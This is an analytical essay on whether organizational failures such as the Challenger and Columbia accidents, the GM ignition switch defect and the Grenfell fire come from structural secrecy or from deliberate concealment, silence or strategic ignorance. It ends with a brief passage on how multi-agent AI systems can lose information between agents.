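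In December, NASA invited proposals for a three-year study of its culture. It gave applicants three weeks, later extended by ten days, and wanted data on cultural change within six months, in time for a review of whether the shuttle was ready to fly again. Vaughan saw this as the return of the production pressure that the Board had criticized. She was no longer a neutral observer by then. Her account also covers only the first year after the accident, so it is better evidence of how hard the reforms were to start than of whether they eventually worked.

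## How much is explained by people who conceal, stay silent or avoid knowing?

In both shuttle accidents, some people who could have passed on what they knew did not. Reinartz decided not to tell Aldrich about the teleconference, and nobody from Columbia's debris team spoke when the chair of the managers' meeting asked for comments. If silences like these account for most organizational failures, structural secrecy explains little, even if Vaughan describes it correctly.

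Suppose a valve in a chemical plant is close to failing, and the monthly report to the company's director does not mention it. The table gives four possible reasons.

| Explanation | Why the director does not hear about the valve |
|---|---|
| Concealment | The plant manager knows and leaves it out, because a shutdown would cost him his bonus |
| Strategic ignorance | The director has cancelled the valve inspections, because she would have to pay for any repairs they called for |
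| Organizational silence | The technicians know, but expect a complaint to be useless or to mark them as troublemakers |
| Structural secrecy | One office has the valve's service record, another has the pressure readings, and nobody has compared them |

The director reads the same report in every case. The first three cases depend on motive, and in those she would probably have learned about the valve if nobody had anything to lose by telling her or by finding out. The people in the two offices in the last row would know no more than they do now even if everyone in the company were selfless.

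### The amoral calculator

The explanation that assumes the most intent is that managers break rules, and hide it, because it pays. Robert Kagan and John Scholz called such a manager an "amoral calculator" in 1984, and Vaughan wrote in 1998 that this was the most widely accepted model of corporate crime. Suppose ignoring a safety rule saves a company $10 million and the fine is $50 million. A manager who sees a one-in-ten chance of getting caught expects to lose $5 million in fines, so he ignores the rule. By the same calculation, hiding the evidence is worth $2.5 million to him if it halves the chance of getting caught.

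Two famous cases made the model persuasive. In 1967, Gilbert Geis published a study of price-fixing by manufacturers of heavy electrical equipment. He quoted chief executives who said they had known it was illegal and harmful. The other case was the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank, according to critics, could easily explode in a rear-end collision. Documents came to light in which, by Vaughan's summary, Ford executives had compared the cost of a redesign with a monetary value for the lives that would be lost without one. According to Leigey and Stelzmiller (2022), a California appeals court held Ford responsible in 1981 and saw a pattern of callous disregard for public safety.

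Both cases support the model less than they seem to. The price-fixing executives knew about the scheme, so their case shows that businesspeople can knowingly break the law, but not that anyone kept a warning from the people in charge. Vaughan also points out that the researchers had not set out to study how people made these decisions, and that they relied on accounts given afterwards.

The Pinto's reputation as a dangerous car is also disputed. A columnist at WardsAuto retracted his reference to exploding Pintos after a Ford manager, who wanted to remain anonymous, called the story a myth. The manager pointed him to a 1991 law review article by Gary Schwartz, who found that such explosions had not killed thousands of people. A lower death toll means the car was less dangerous than its reputation suggests, but it does not show how Ford made its decisions.

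Lee and Ermann (1999) offer a more direct challenge in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*. Drawing on original documents and new interviews, they argue that Ford never made a "decision" to market an unsafe car. They see the Pinto as the routine product of separate units within Ford, which were part of a larger network of organizations. If they are right, the standard example of calculated wrongdoing is much closer to structural secrecy. But any interviewees who had worked on the car had a reason to prefer an account that blamed no one, and people can knowingly tolerate a danger for years without ever meeting to decide on it. The case no longer clearly supports either explanation.

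The calculator model can also be tested indirectly, because managers who weigh penalties should respond to them. Vaughan's review found little sign that they do. One study followed white-collar offenders for 126 months after prison and found that their sentences had not deterred them. Surveys that described an offense to managers found some deterrent effect in some situations, but they told the managers that the act was illegal and what the penalties might be, which real managers often do not know. The evidence against calculation is not strong either. If the manager in the example thought he had a one in a hundred chance of getting caught, he would still calculate that ignoring the safety rule was worthwhile, even if the fine were doubled.

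### Seventeen cases of government lawbreaking

Grabosky (1989), in *Wayward Governance*, compared the model with 17 cases of unlawful conduct in the Australian public sector. He found a careful weighing of risks and benefits in one case, a Northern Territory minister's decision to bulldoze an Aboriginal sacred site. He thought the model "perhaps" applied to a second, an illegal telephone-tapping program that the New South Wales police ran for nearly twenty years. Vaughan cites him as finding that the model fit two of the 17 cases.

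The figure counts only cases of calculation, and many people break the law deliberately without calculating anything. Officers at Grafton prison routinely beat prisoners, with the complicity of the head of the prison service. They knew what they were doing, but Grabosky describes a practice that each generation of officers took over from the last. The other fifteen cases were therefore not necessarily innocent.

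His results also fit poorly with structural secrecy. Poor communication played a smaller part than he had expected. One of his few examples was an engineer who did not properly explain a construction procedure to a power-line crew, four of whom died. Organizational complexity did not matter much either, since he found similar lapses in small agencies. Failure by middle managers to supervise was a more common problem. In Perth, a government solicitor's office neglected the test case against a tax-avoidance scheme, and nobody senior checked its progress. The delay contributed to the loss of hundreds of millions of dollars in tax.

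The neglected file also shows that the answer depends heavily on how a case is classified. Grabosky treats it as a failure of management. Someone who follows Vaughan could classify the same facts as structural secrecy, on the grounds that the senior lawyer depended on his staff to tell him about the file.

Grabosky did not choose his cases at random, and he says they may lean towards the sensational. They also had to involve actual or alleged unlawful conduct, which excludes failures in which everyone followed the rules, where structural secrecy should matter most. But only one of the 17 cases came to light directly through a leak from inside, and the leakers wanted to embarrass a political enemy. If insiders so rarely expose wrongdoing, there may be many similar cases that Grabosky could not have known about.

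### Secrets that managers can justify

People who keep secrets at work often think they are right to do so. *Legitimating Organizational Secrecy* describes a British insurance company whose senior managers kept quiet about plans to cut about 75 jobs. The researchers interviewed 13 managers every three months for a year. They set out to study dilemmas about values during a large reorganization, but shifted their focus to secrecy when they realized the managers were keeping a secret.

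They identified seven kinds of justification, including appeals to morality and to procedure, and found that the managers' reasons changed as the announcement approached. They argued that these justifications let the managers keep the secret without any apparent self-reproach. The company was owned by its customers and prided itself on social responsibility, so its managers were not obvious examples of amoral calculators.

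The interviews took place while the managers were still keeping the secret, so they are less vulnerable to hindsight than most evidence on concealment. But they covered only one company, which chose the managers the researchers could meet. Managers are also more likely to discuss a secret that they plan to reveal soon and think they can defend, and someone hiding a dangerous valve would probably refuse to give four interviews about it.

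Secrecy about job losses is not unusual. The same paper mentions a German retailer that kept its list of shop closures secret, and a Swedish drug company that consulted union representatives on condition that they did not tell employees about planned redundancies. In all three companies, people at the top kept knowledge from people below them. These cases show that deliberate secrecy is an ordinary part of management. But Vaughan was mainly concerned with knowledge that fails to reach the top, so they provide little evidence of how often deliberate secrecy causes accidents.

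Colleagues also keep things from each other. Connelly, Zweig and colleagues (2012) studied knowledge hiding, which means deliberately withholding something that another person has asked for. In three studies using different methods, they distinguished evasive hiding, rationalized hiding (declining and giving a reason) and playing dumb. People who distrusted their colleagues were more likely to do each of the three.

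Such research depends heavily on people's reports about themselves, and some will not admit to hiding anything. Asking their colleagues would not solve this, because someone who plays dumb well looks the same as someone who does not know. The definition also leaves out knowledge that nobody asked for, so it would not cover Reinartz's silence towards Aldrich, who did not know there was anything to ask about.

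*Knowledge Hiding in Organizations*, a summary of this research from Queen's School of Business, says that people who fail to share knowledge usually just lack it. Sundaresan (2026) similarly claims in *Hivemind* that most of the unwritten, experience-based knowledge people don't share at work goes unshared because they are busy, nobody prompts them, or they don't know who could use it, rather than because they deliberately conceal it. This is plausible, but Sundaresan does not measure it. He is also proposing a system in which AI assistants pass knowledge between colleagues, which would be most useful if he were right.

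### Arranging not to know

A manager who never learns about a problem has nothing to conceal. In *Making Silence Matter*, Rappert (2010) cites the sociologist Linsey McGoey's observation that people can embrace or even manufacture ignorance to deflect blame. Grabosky explains that people have an incentive for this strategic ignorance because being ignorant of wrongdoing carries less stigma and guilt than condoning it.

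Suppose the director who cancelled the valve inspections knew that they had a 10% chance of finding a fault, and that she would have to spend $20 million repairing any fault they found. An undetected fault would cost the company an average of $8 million in compensation. Inspecting would therefore cost $2 million on average and not inspecting would cost $0.8 million, so she would not inspect, even if an accident would do $100 million of damage to the neighbors. If a court would charge the company $30 million for a fault it had avoided looking for, not inspecting would cost $3 million on average and she would order the inspections.

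Structural secrecy would not change in response to the court's policy in this way, because nobody chose it. But the director's denial sounds the same whether she avoided knowing or the organization's structure kept her from knowing, and it may be truthful. Her denial is also more believable in a large organization, because people know that directors cannot read everything. She can even choose a structure that will keep her ignorant, for example by asking for one-page summaries.

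In three of Grabosky's cases, ministers said they had not known about misconduct in their own departments. Subordinates disputed this in two of them, one about a payment by a dairy exporter and the other about mass prosecutions for social security fraud. Three agencies had planned the social security operation together, and when it collapsed, the main participants quickly said they had been kept out of the relevant part. In the third case, about the beaten prisoners, officials had not told the minister about an internal investigation that reflected badly on the department. He may really have been unaware of some things, because others had concealed them.

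These cases show that claims of ignorance are useful to the people who make them, but not how many of the claims were false, or how many were true only because people had arranged not to know. A committee that examined the dairy case recommended communicating in writing rather than orally, which would at least leave a record of what a minister had received.

### Keeping quiet

Organizational silence requires the least intent to harm anyone. In a model published in 2000, Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken suggested that employees come to share the belief that speaking up is dangerous or useless by talking to and watching each other. They then keep quiet, and managers don't hear about problems that may be common knowledge among their staff.

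Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 people who worked full-time and took part-time business courses at a large urban university. Thirty-four (85%) had at some point felt unable to tell their superiors about an issue they considered important. Only about half generally felt comfortable speaking up. The table shows the issues people most often kept quiet about and some of the reasons they gave. Most people named more than one.

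| Subject they kept quiet about | Share | Reason for keeping quiet | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague's or boss's performance | 37.5% | Getting a bad label, such as "complainer" | 30% |
| How the organization works or performs | 35% | Damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| Pay | 27.5% | It would make no difference | 25% |
| Disagreement with company policies or decisions | 22.5% | Punishment, such as losing a promotion | 22.5% |

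Fear of punishment was only one of many reasons people stayed silent. One woman did not want to go over her boss's head because she liked him and thought he would feel betrayed. Such silence is harder to detect than a cover-up, because even a kind manager who threatens nobody may hear very little.

Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 said that colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. Any one of them could have informed the boss without combining their knowledge with anyone else's, unlike in a hidden profile, where each person holds a separate piece of the information.

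The 85% includes anyone who had kept quiet even once, however minor the issue and however often they had otherwise spoken up. The participants volunteered knowing that the study was about raising problems with superiors, which may have attracted people with a story to tell. Even if the 40 participants had been a random sample, the plausible range would be roughly 71% to 93%. Participants also explained their own silence, and they may have been more comfortable citing fear than indifference.

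Other research suggests the problem extends beyond business students. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* cites a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged employees to speak openly. A later project, described by NYU Stern, combined a laboratory experiment with surveys of healthcare workers and employees in many other industries. It found that people who felt powerless were more likely to keep quiet, but much less so if they thought their supervisor was open to their views.

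Silence also overlaps with structural secrecy, because hierarchy contributes to both. 30% of the interviewees blamed structures or cultures closed to communication from below, and one said that junior staff in her firm did not speak unless spoken to. An extra level of management can lose a warning by condensing it, and can also make a junior employee feel too unimportant to give the warning. Removing the level might help with both problems, but an investigator who blamed only structure or only fear would miss one of the level's effects.

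### What disaster collections can show

*Man-made Catastrophes and Risk Information Concealment*, by Dmitry Chernov and Didier Sornette, contains the largest set of relevant disasters considered here, with some 25 cases including Bhopal, Chernobyl, Enron and the subprime mortgage crisis. *Examples of Risk Information Concealment Practice* (Chernov and Sornette, 2015) begins with the Vajont dam in Italy, where a landslide into the reservoir in October 1963 sent a wave over the dam that killed at least 1,921 people.

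The book uses "concealment" for two kinds of behavior, so its total number of cases is not a count of either one. It also counts Challenger as a case, though Vaughan regards that accident as the leading example of structural secrecy. Adding up the cases from both sources would therefore count the same accident as evidence for two rival explanations.

*Averting Disaster Before It Strikes*, a later book by Chernov, Ayoub and colleagues, describes a pattern common to some major industrial disasters, in which workers knew that the situation was dangerous but nobody dared to tell the people who could have acted. This is organizational silence more than concealment for gain. The pattern does not fit Columbia, where engineers asked for pictures and nobody knew about the hole in the wing.

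Because these collections contain only disasters, they cannot show how much silence or concealment raises the risk of one. *Causes of Failures in Intra-Organizational Risk Transmission* (Chernov, Sornette and colleagues, 2022) reports one cause that appeared in 18 of 20 disasters, or 90%. If the same factor were also present in 85% of similar organizations that had no disaster, finding it would multiply the odds of a disaster by only 1.06 (0.90/0.85). If it were present in just 30% of them, finding it would triple the odds. Determining the actual effect would require studying the organizations that had no disaster too.

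Hindsight adds to the difficulty. After an explosion, investigators look for someone who was worried about the plant and can usually find one, but they don't interview worried technicians at plants that never exploded.

### How common is intentional withholding?

Small acts of withholding appear to be very common. Of the employees Milliken and colleagues interviewed, 85% had at some time kept quiet about something important, and the insurance managers treated secrecy as a normal part of their work. Calculated wrongdoing appears to be much rarer, at least in Grabosky's cases, where it occurred in one or two of 17. The two figures cannot be compared, because one counts employees and the other counts cases, and neither measures how many failures such behavior explains.

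Concealment could explain considerably more failures than investigators find. Suppose they examine 100 failures and find deliberate concealment in 20. If they detect half of all concealment, the true number is 40, and if they detect a quarter, it is 80. Rappert thinks concealment almost always leaves traces, which would favor the lower number. But a trace helps only if someone looks for it and recognizes it, and the detection rate is hard to estimate because undetected concealment is known mainly to the people who did it.

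Even perfect records would not yield a simple percentage for each cause. Suppose the report about the valve was so long that the director would have missed the warning, but the plant manager had deleted the warning anyway. Neither a shorter report nor an honest manager would have prevented the accident alone, so by that test each cause explains 0% of it. Now suppose the manager could delete the warning only because no other office had a copy. Either a second copy or an honest manager would have prevented the accident, so each cause explains 100% of it and the shares total 200%.

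A study could still estimate how often each factor was present and how often removing it would have prevented the failure, but it would need a random sample of failures, a comparison group of organizations that did not fail, and evidence of motive that did not depend on asking the people involved. No existing study has all three, so nobody can say what share of organizational failures comes from structural secrecy and what share from people who conceal, stay silent or avoid knowing.

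## How can investigators tell structural secrecy from concealment?

Investigators of a single failure can often learn what each person knew and when, what they could have done about it, and what happened to the records. At the chemical plant, the offices' files could show whether anyone had known about the valve.

### Four tests

| Question | Answer if structural secrecy | Answer if concealment |
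|---|---|---|
| Did the person holding the fact see what it meant? | No, or only in part | Yes |
| Was there a usable channel for reporting it? | No, or nobody saw a reason to use it | Yes, and the person avoided it |
| Did anyone alter records or ask not to be told? | No | Often |
| What would have changed the outcome? | Removing the boundary between people | Removing the motive |

After an accident, people have a strong motive to deny having understood a fact, so how they acted beforehand is better evidence. A manager who called a fault harmless but stopped driving the car probably understood the danger.

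A channel is usable only if it leads to someone who can act and a request made through it has a real chance of being granted. Columbia's engineers had no such channel when they asked for pictures of the shuttle. If people had a usable channel but were afraid to use it, that points to organizational silence. Asking not to be told points to strategic ignorance.

Altered records are strong evidence of concealment, but their absence is only weak evidence against it. Suppose an investigator initially thinks concealment and structural secrecy are equally likely. Suppose also that people who conceal something leave a doctored record in 30% of cases, and honest people leave something that looks like one in 3%. Finding such a record raises the probability of concealment from 50% to 91%, while finding none lowers it only to 42%.

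Investigators can't rerun a disaster without the motive for concealment or without the boundary between departments, but they can sometimes find a comparison. They can look at how the same departments handled a similar problem when less was at stake, or at what happened once one person had all the facts.

### The General Motors ignition switch

From 2002, General Motors (GM) sold small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A driver's knee could knock the key out of the "run" position while driving, which cut the engine, power steering, power brakes and airbags. GM did not recall any of the cars for this defect until February 2014. By September 2015 it had acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have disabled the airbags. IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) gives a higher total of 124 deaths and 275 serious injuries.

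GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate. According to The Vindicator's *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released*, he blamed engineering ignorance and bureaucratic delay rather than a deliberate cover-up. But in 2015 federal prosecutors charged GM with a scheme to conceal the defect from its regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). GM gave up $900 million, and the prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years and then drop it if GM kept to the terms. The charges and a statement of facts that GM accepted as true are attached to the US Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015).

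Each of these accounts fits some years better than others, so they conflict less than they seem to. The table applies the tests to the events in the statement of facts.

| Period | What the people involved knew | What they did | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 2004–05 | Cars stalled, but reviewers did not think of the airbags | Closed the reviews without a recall | Structural secrecy about the airbags |
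| Bulletin to dealers, 2005 | Customers would call the problem "stalling" | Left the word out on purpose | Concealment of the stalling |
| New switch, 2006 | The switch engineer knew the part had changed | Kept the old part number | Unclear |
| Crash inquiries, 2007–11 | Airbags failed when the power was off, for unknown reasons | Followed up slowly | Structural secrecy and neglect |
| Spring 2012 to February 2014 | The switch could disable the airbags | Kept the matter out of the recall process | Concealment |

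Some GM employees understood by 2001 that the airbags would not work if the switch was off. By 2005, others knew that the switch could turn off while the car was moving. Together, GM's employees knew enough to recognize the danger, but the people who reviewed the switch that summer do not seem to have connected the two facts.

GM had even created a committee that should have made the connection. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes a review group drawn from across the vehicle's systems so that its members could recognize when a problem in one part affected another. Like the students in the hidden-profile experiments, they could meet together and still miss the answer.

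Structural secrecy does not excuse every decision GM made in those years. The manager responsible for the Cobalt's performance thought the switch was a potential safety problem because a driver could suddenly lose power steering and brakes. He was not thinking of the airbags, but he wanted a fix regardless of cost. Others overruled him, rejecting an improved key that would have cost less than a dollar per car and finding no "acceptable business case" for the proposed solutions.

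DBusiness' *GM Receives ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Report* reports that GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, later said Valukas had found no evidence that any employee traded safety against cost. Her claim is consistent with the rejected key only because the engineers had already decided that stalling was not a safety issue. NHTSA agreed that stalling was not always one. But in March 2010, GM recalled Cobalts for an unrelated power-steering fault and acknowledged that losing power steering was itself a safety defect. GM did not recall the switch, although it caused the same loss.

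### One document, two explanations

The 2005 bulletin told dealers how to reduce the risk of the key turning. An earlier version had called the problem a "stall", but the senior manager of GM's product investigations group ordered the word left out of the new version to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention. A dealer who searched for "stall" would therefore not find the bulletin. Only about 430 customers received the key insert it recommended.

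This meets the test for altering records, and the manager understood what he was leaving out. He considered the omitted fact embarrassing, but he does not appear to have known then that the switch could disable the airbags, which made it deadly. Investigators should therefore apply the tests separately to each fact as well as to each period.

The 2006 switch change is harder to judge. The engineer in charge approved a stronger switch for new cars but, against GM's usual practice, kept the old part number, so nobody could tell the two apart without opening them. When investigators asked him in early 2012 whether any change could explain why newer cars were safer, he said no. He denied it again under oath in April 2013. The next day he took apart an old switch and a new one and saw the difference.

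He may have been hiding his earlier approval of a switch that he knew had failed GM's own specification. But GM had internal documents about the change, other engineers knew of it, and a note from March 2007 recorded it. He could also have forgotten the change after six or seven years. The admitted facts do not establish his motive, but whatever it was, the people investigating the airbags spent months trying to explain a difference that one of their colleagues had created, because of the missing number.

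### When one person had both facts

Outsiders connected the switch to the airbags long before GM's investigators did. In February 2007, a police officer who examined a Cobalt after a fatal crash in Wisconsin wrote that the switch position seemed to have prevented the airbags from working. Researchers at Indiana University suggested the same explanation two months later and cited GM's own bulletin.

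An airbag engineer at GM who worked mainly with its lawyers was collecting reports of similar crashes. By early 2011, the lawyers knew that something about the ignition was causing airbags to fail, but nobody had traced it to the weak switch. The lawyers took the unusual step of arranging a meeting with the product investigations group, which then did little for more than six months.

In March 2012, engineers went to a salvage yard to look for an electrical fault. One of them noticed how easily a Cobalt's key turned. They sent a colleague to a bait and tackle shop for scales for weighing fish, and measured the force needed to turn the key. An electrical engineer then searched for customer complaints and found the 2005 bulletin. The next day he told his boss that the switch was probably the cause.

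After years of confusion, the link took about a day to find once one person had both pieces of information, which is good evidence that the boundary between departments had mattered. The boundary doesn't explain the lack of urgency, because NHTSA had asked GM about the failing airbags in 2007, and the product investigations group had begun a review but not followed it up.

The same evidence makes structural secrecy a poor explanation for what happened next. The electrical engineer's boss informed the lawyer who advised on recalls and the manager who had removed the word "stall". In May, a second visit to a salvage yard confirmed that most of the older cars had weak switches. The law gave GM five working days to report a safety defect once it had identified one. GM also had a formal process for this situation, but the managers discussed the switch in "offline" meetings outside it.

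In slides for NHTSA, GM reported that in 2012 a problem took an average of 33 days to enter the main recall process and another 13 to reach a decision. The switch took about 804 days of formal investigation to reach even the preliminary stage, and another 87 to reach a decision. In 2005, when the stalling problem looked much less serious, the same group had promptly brought it to that preliminary stage. GM's departments had not become divided enough since then to explain the delay, but the consequences of admitting the defect had grown.

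The averages may make GM look better than it was, since GM was using them to reassure its regulator, and a difficult case can legitimately take longer. Investigators did not know until 2013 why newer cars had stronger switches, but they had already identified a group of cars with the defect and could have reported those. An executive who oversaw some of the meetings said they were held to design the remedy and settle the recall's scope, since the group already knew the cause.

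In October 2012, GM representatives, including the safety director, described the company's recall process to NHTSA as prompt and methodical without mentioning the ignition switch. Even if they always intended to disclose it once they had spare parts and good answers ready, the planned delay was concealment, because they knew the regulator would want the information immediately. In June 2013, a 23-year-old man in Quebec died when his 2007 Cobalt hit trees and the driver's airbag did not deploy. The car's data recorder showed the ignition in the "accessory" position.

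### What "concealed" means in a settlement

Prosecutors charged GM with concealing the defect, but GM admitted only that it "failed to disclose" it and misled consumers. Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx said the company "actively concealed the truth", according to ABA Journal's *GM will pay $900M to end US criminal probe over ignition-switch issues*. The case ended in an agreement, so no jury heard the witnesses or decided which description was accurate.

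The law also influenced the wording. Congress had set no criminal penalty for missing the five-day deadline, so prosecutors had to show that GM broke some other law, and they chose one against concealing facts from the government. The charge of concealment starts in 2012, but this does not mean that prosecutors considered GM's earlier conduct innocent. GM had gone through bankruptcy in 2009, and the new company did not accept responsibility for what the old one had done.

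The specific acts described in the statement of facts are therefore better evidence than the labels. GM agreed that a manager removed a word to avoid the regulator's attention, which is concealment regardless of the label used in a settlement.

### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017, a fire started on the fourth floor of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London. It spread rapidly up the building's flammable cladding and killed 72 people. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry published its final report in 2024. Its chairman, Sir Martin Moore-Bick, said that most of those responsible had contributed through incompetence and some through "dishonesty and greed".

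The findings of dishonesty concern the companies that made the building materials. Inside Housing's *Systematic dishonesty by product manufacturers very significant reason for Grenfell’s deadly cladding* reports that the Inquiry found Arconic, which made the cladding panels, "deliberately concealed from the market" how dangerous they were. The Inquiry also found that Celotex, an insulation manufacturer, set out to mislead customers so that it could enter the market for high-rise buildings. If these findings are right, both companies knew what they were withholding and could have told their customers.

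The companies and public bodies that chose, fitted or regulated the materials are harder to classify. Scottish Construction Now's *Grenfell* quotes the Inquiry's criticism of their "merry-go-round of buck-passing", which describes divided responsibility rather than divided knowledge. Suppose an architect, a builder and a building inspector all know that a wall panel is untested, but each thinks testing it is someone else's job. They have the same information, so pooling it would not help. Structural secrecy begins when each assumes that another has already tested the panel, because then none of them knows that it is untested.

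Central government's failure fits structural secrecy less well. As quoted by ASIS International, the Inquiry found that government and other responsible bodies had failed for decades to "act on the information available to them". According to BBC News' *Grenfell's 'path to disaster' that led to 72 deaths*, governments had ignored, delayed or disregarded concerns about safety. Officials who disregard a warning have already received it, so better communication alone would not have been enough.

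Dishonesty and fragmentation probably made each other worse. A builder who cannot test a panel depends on the manufacturer's data, much as NASA's reviewers depended on the work group, so many honest people can pass on false data without knowing it. Housing Today's *Construction’s day of reckoning as Grenfell Inquiry finds severe failings across industry* explains that the Inquiry recommended a single construction regulator reporting to one minister. This would make it harder for each body to assume that another was checking, but a manufacturer could still deceive the regulator unless the regulator could check the data independently.

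No criminal court has yet tested these findings. On 30 September 2026, London's Metropolitan Police announced that they had sent prosecutors full case files on 54 people and 20 organizations, according to The Standard's *UK police ask prosecutors to consider manslaughter charges over Grenfell fire*. Designing Buildings' *Grenfell investigation files passed to CPS* (2026) reports that the organizations include the housing ministry and the local council. Prosecutors have not yet brought charges but have promised decisions before the tenth anniversary of the fire in June 2027. London Loves Business' *Grenfell fire* reports that trials are unlikely to start before 2029.

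The possible offenses range from fraud to gross negligence manslaughter. Fraud requires dishonesty, but a person can be grossly negligent without hiding anything. The charges may therefore show which explanation prosecutors think they can prove against each defendant.

### How an archive misleads

Investigators collect documents that nobody had in one place before the failure. UKNIP's *Grenfell investigation* reports that the police gathered 165 million electronic files and that their summary reports alone exceed four million words. At 250 words a minute, reading just the summaries would take nearly seven working weeks. Before the fire, each person involved saw only a tiny part of this material and had other work to do.

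The GM case is easier to follow because the prosecutors already knew which switch to ask about, and their statement of facts left out almost everything else that GM's engineers were working on. Anyone can read it in less than an hour and learn in quick succession that airbags need power and that the switch cut the power. This makes it hard to judge GM's 2005 reviewers fairly, since they look foolish or dishonest by comparison.

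A warning that looks obvious in an archive may have been weak evidence when it was written. Suppose an engineer has 200 open problems, five of which will eventually kill someone. A colleague has written worried memos about 100 of them, including all five deadly ones. Before any crash, a problem with a memo has a 5% chance of being deadly. After a crash, investigators pull the one relevant file, find the memo and ask how anyone could have ignored it.

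Investigators can reduce this distortion by choosing a date and reconstructing what a particular person had received by then, including the irrelevant papers. They could also give the same papers to independent engineers who don't know what happened and see whether those engineers spot the danger. Vaughan recommends working from decision records made at the time, as she did for Challenger.

Relying only on archives can also make people look more ignorant than they were. Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect* reports that several GM employees told Valukas they took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. The missing notes are also a reason to suspect that people were avoiding a record, although the employees may have misjudged what the lawyers wanted.

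### How a structural explanation can shelter people

An organization under investigation may prefer to blame its structure, because this shifts blame away from people who could go to prison. Grenfell's "merry-go-round" gave every party a similar advantage, since each could point to the others' responsibilities.

The Center for Auto Safety (2014), an American consumer group, made this accusation about GM. It wrote to Valukas that his report amounted to "a corporate defense against criminal charges". It argued that he had omitted evidence that top managers regarded stalling as a safety defect, and had not considered GM's handling of injury reports that revealed deaths from the switch as early as 2004. If that is correct, GM had good reason to act even if nobody thought of the airbags, and structural secrecy explains much less of the delay.

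Valukas was not independent of GM, which had hired him and which he and two colleagues at his law firm later represented in the settlement. His task also favored finding organizational causes. He told senators that GM had asked him to determine why the recall took so long, according to the US Senate Commerce Committee's *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2014).

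None of this proves that he protected anyone. GM forced out 15 employees when it released his findings, and prosecutors later praised the company's internal investigation and the "unvarnished facts" it had given them. The prosecutors' case probably relied partly on that investigation, so investigators cannot treat his account and theirs as fully independent.

Valukas wrote that the switch had passed through an "astonishing number" of committees, and that he could not identify any decision-maker. That may be true of some decisions, but the prosecutors could identify, by job title, who removed "stall" from the bulletin, who kept the old part number and who agreed to postpone the recall decision in November 2013. A structural explanation is more convincing when investigators can identify which fact was not passed on, which organizational boundary stopped it, and when someone got it across, but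 they need another explanation for what happened from that date on.

### Who deserves blame?

If investigators mistake structural secrecy for concealment, they may punish people who had no way of knowing better and teach the rest to write less down. If they make the opposite mistake, they may restructure the organization but leave a dishonest manager in place.

Vaughan holds individuals responsible even when the causes are structural. She considers punishment appropriate when people's actions cause social harm, because it holds them publicly accountable and can serve as restitution or retribution. But she argues that punishment "does not go far enough". If a company replaces a manager but keeps the same goals and structure, the next manager faces the same pressures and gets the same incomplete information. Fines can even increase the financial strain that encouraged the violation.

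Vaughan draws on the legal scholar Christopher Stone, who proposed in 1975 that courts use settlements to change how information moves inside companies. Courts could require internal reporting systems, install government inspectors and protect whistleblowers. Vaughan also favors frequent visits by regulators, who may notice what employees take for granted, though she admits that some employees would hide their violations more carefully.

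The GM settlement combined punishment with this kind of reform. An independent monitor would review, among other things, how GM shared lawsuit allegations and engineering analyses with the people who decided on recalls. Lawyers and product investigators had struggled to share such information. JURIST's *GM reaches $900 million settlement of criminal charges over faulty ignition switches* (2015) reported that prosecutors charged no individual employee, so the punishment fell on the company. Vaughan's position would support the monitor, but it also gives a reason to hold the people who delayed the recall personally responsible.

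To blame a company for concealment, investigators have to decide what counts as the company's knowledge. GM had a legal duty to report the defect, but no employee had authority to disclose a defect until a committee of three vice presidents had decided that it existed. If GM knew only what that committee had decided, it could avoid knowing about a defect for as long as the committee didn't meet. The prosecutors avoided this problem by dating the concealment from spring 2012, when particular engineers, managers and lawyers understood the danger.

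The collective knowledge doctrine, associated with the 1987 case United States v. Bank of New England, goes further by adding up what different employees know. The total is close to what logicians call distributed knowledge. By that standard, GM already knew in 2005 that the switch could disable airbags, because different employees knew the necessary facts. The doctrine removes a company's incentive to keep its departments apart in order to stay innocent.

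But the doctrine also implies that the hospital with the double-strength vials knew its ward was dangerous, although nobody there did. Courts have since limited the doctrine. There is a strong argument for limits where an offense requires an intention to deceive, because the honest intentions of several employees cannot add up to a dishonest one, even when the separate facts they know add up to a conclusion that none of them has drawn.

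A law could instead require companies to bring certain facts together, such as crash reports and changes to safety-related parts, and penalize those that do not. A court could then hold a company responsible for failures like GM's in 2005 without finding that anyone had lied about the airbags.

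## Do groups of AI agents lose knowledge between them?

Investigators at NASA and GM could rarely rule out a private motive for withholding a missing fact, because almost everyone involved had a job to protect. AI agents have no salary, career or rivals, so studying a group of them working towards the same result comes closer to testing whether structure alone can cause an organization to lose knowledge.

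Developers often build a group of AI agents around a coordinating agent, which splits a task into parts and gives each part to a worker agent. The workers send back summaries of their work. Each agent can take into account only the text in its own context window, which has a maximum length and holds its instructions, the messages it has received and its own earlier steps. A fact in one worker's window doesn't affect the other agents unless someone passes it on or they can look it up.

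Suppose an online shop stops taking payments. A coordinator asks one worker to read the network logs, another the hardware readings and a third the software's error messages. Each worker reads 50,000 words and reports back in 200, so the coordinator has to find the cause from 600 words, or 0.4% of what the workers read. If the only clues are a brief network delay and a slightly warm server, the two workers who see them may each leave out a detail that looks trivial alone, like the four units at the factory.

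### A bridge, a tunnel and a hill

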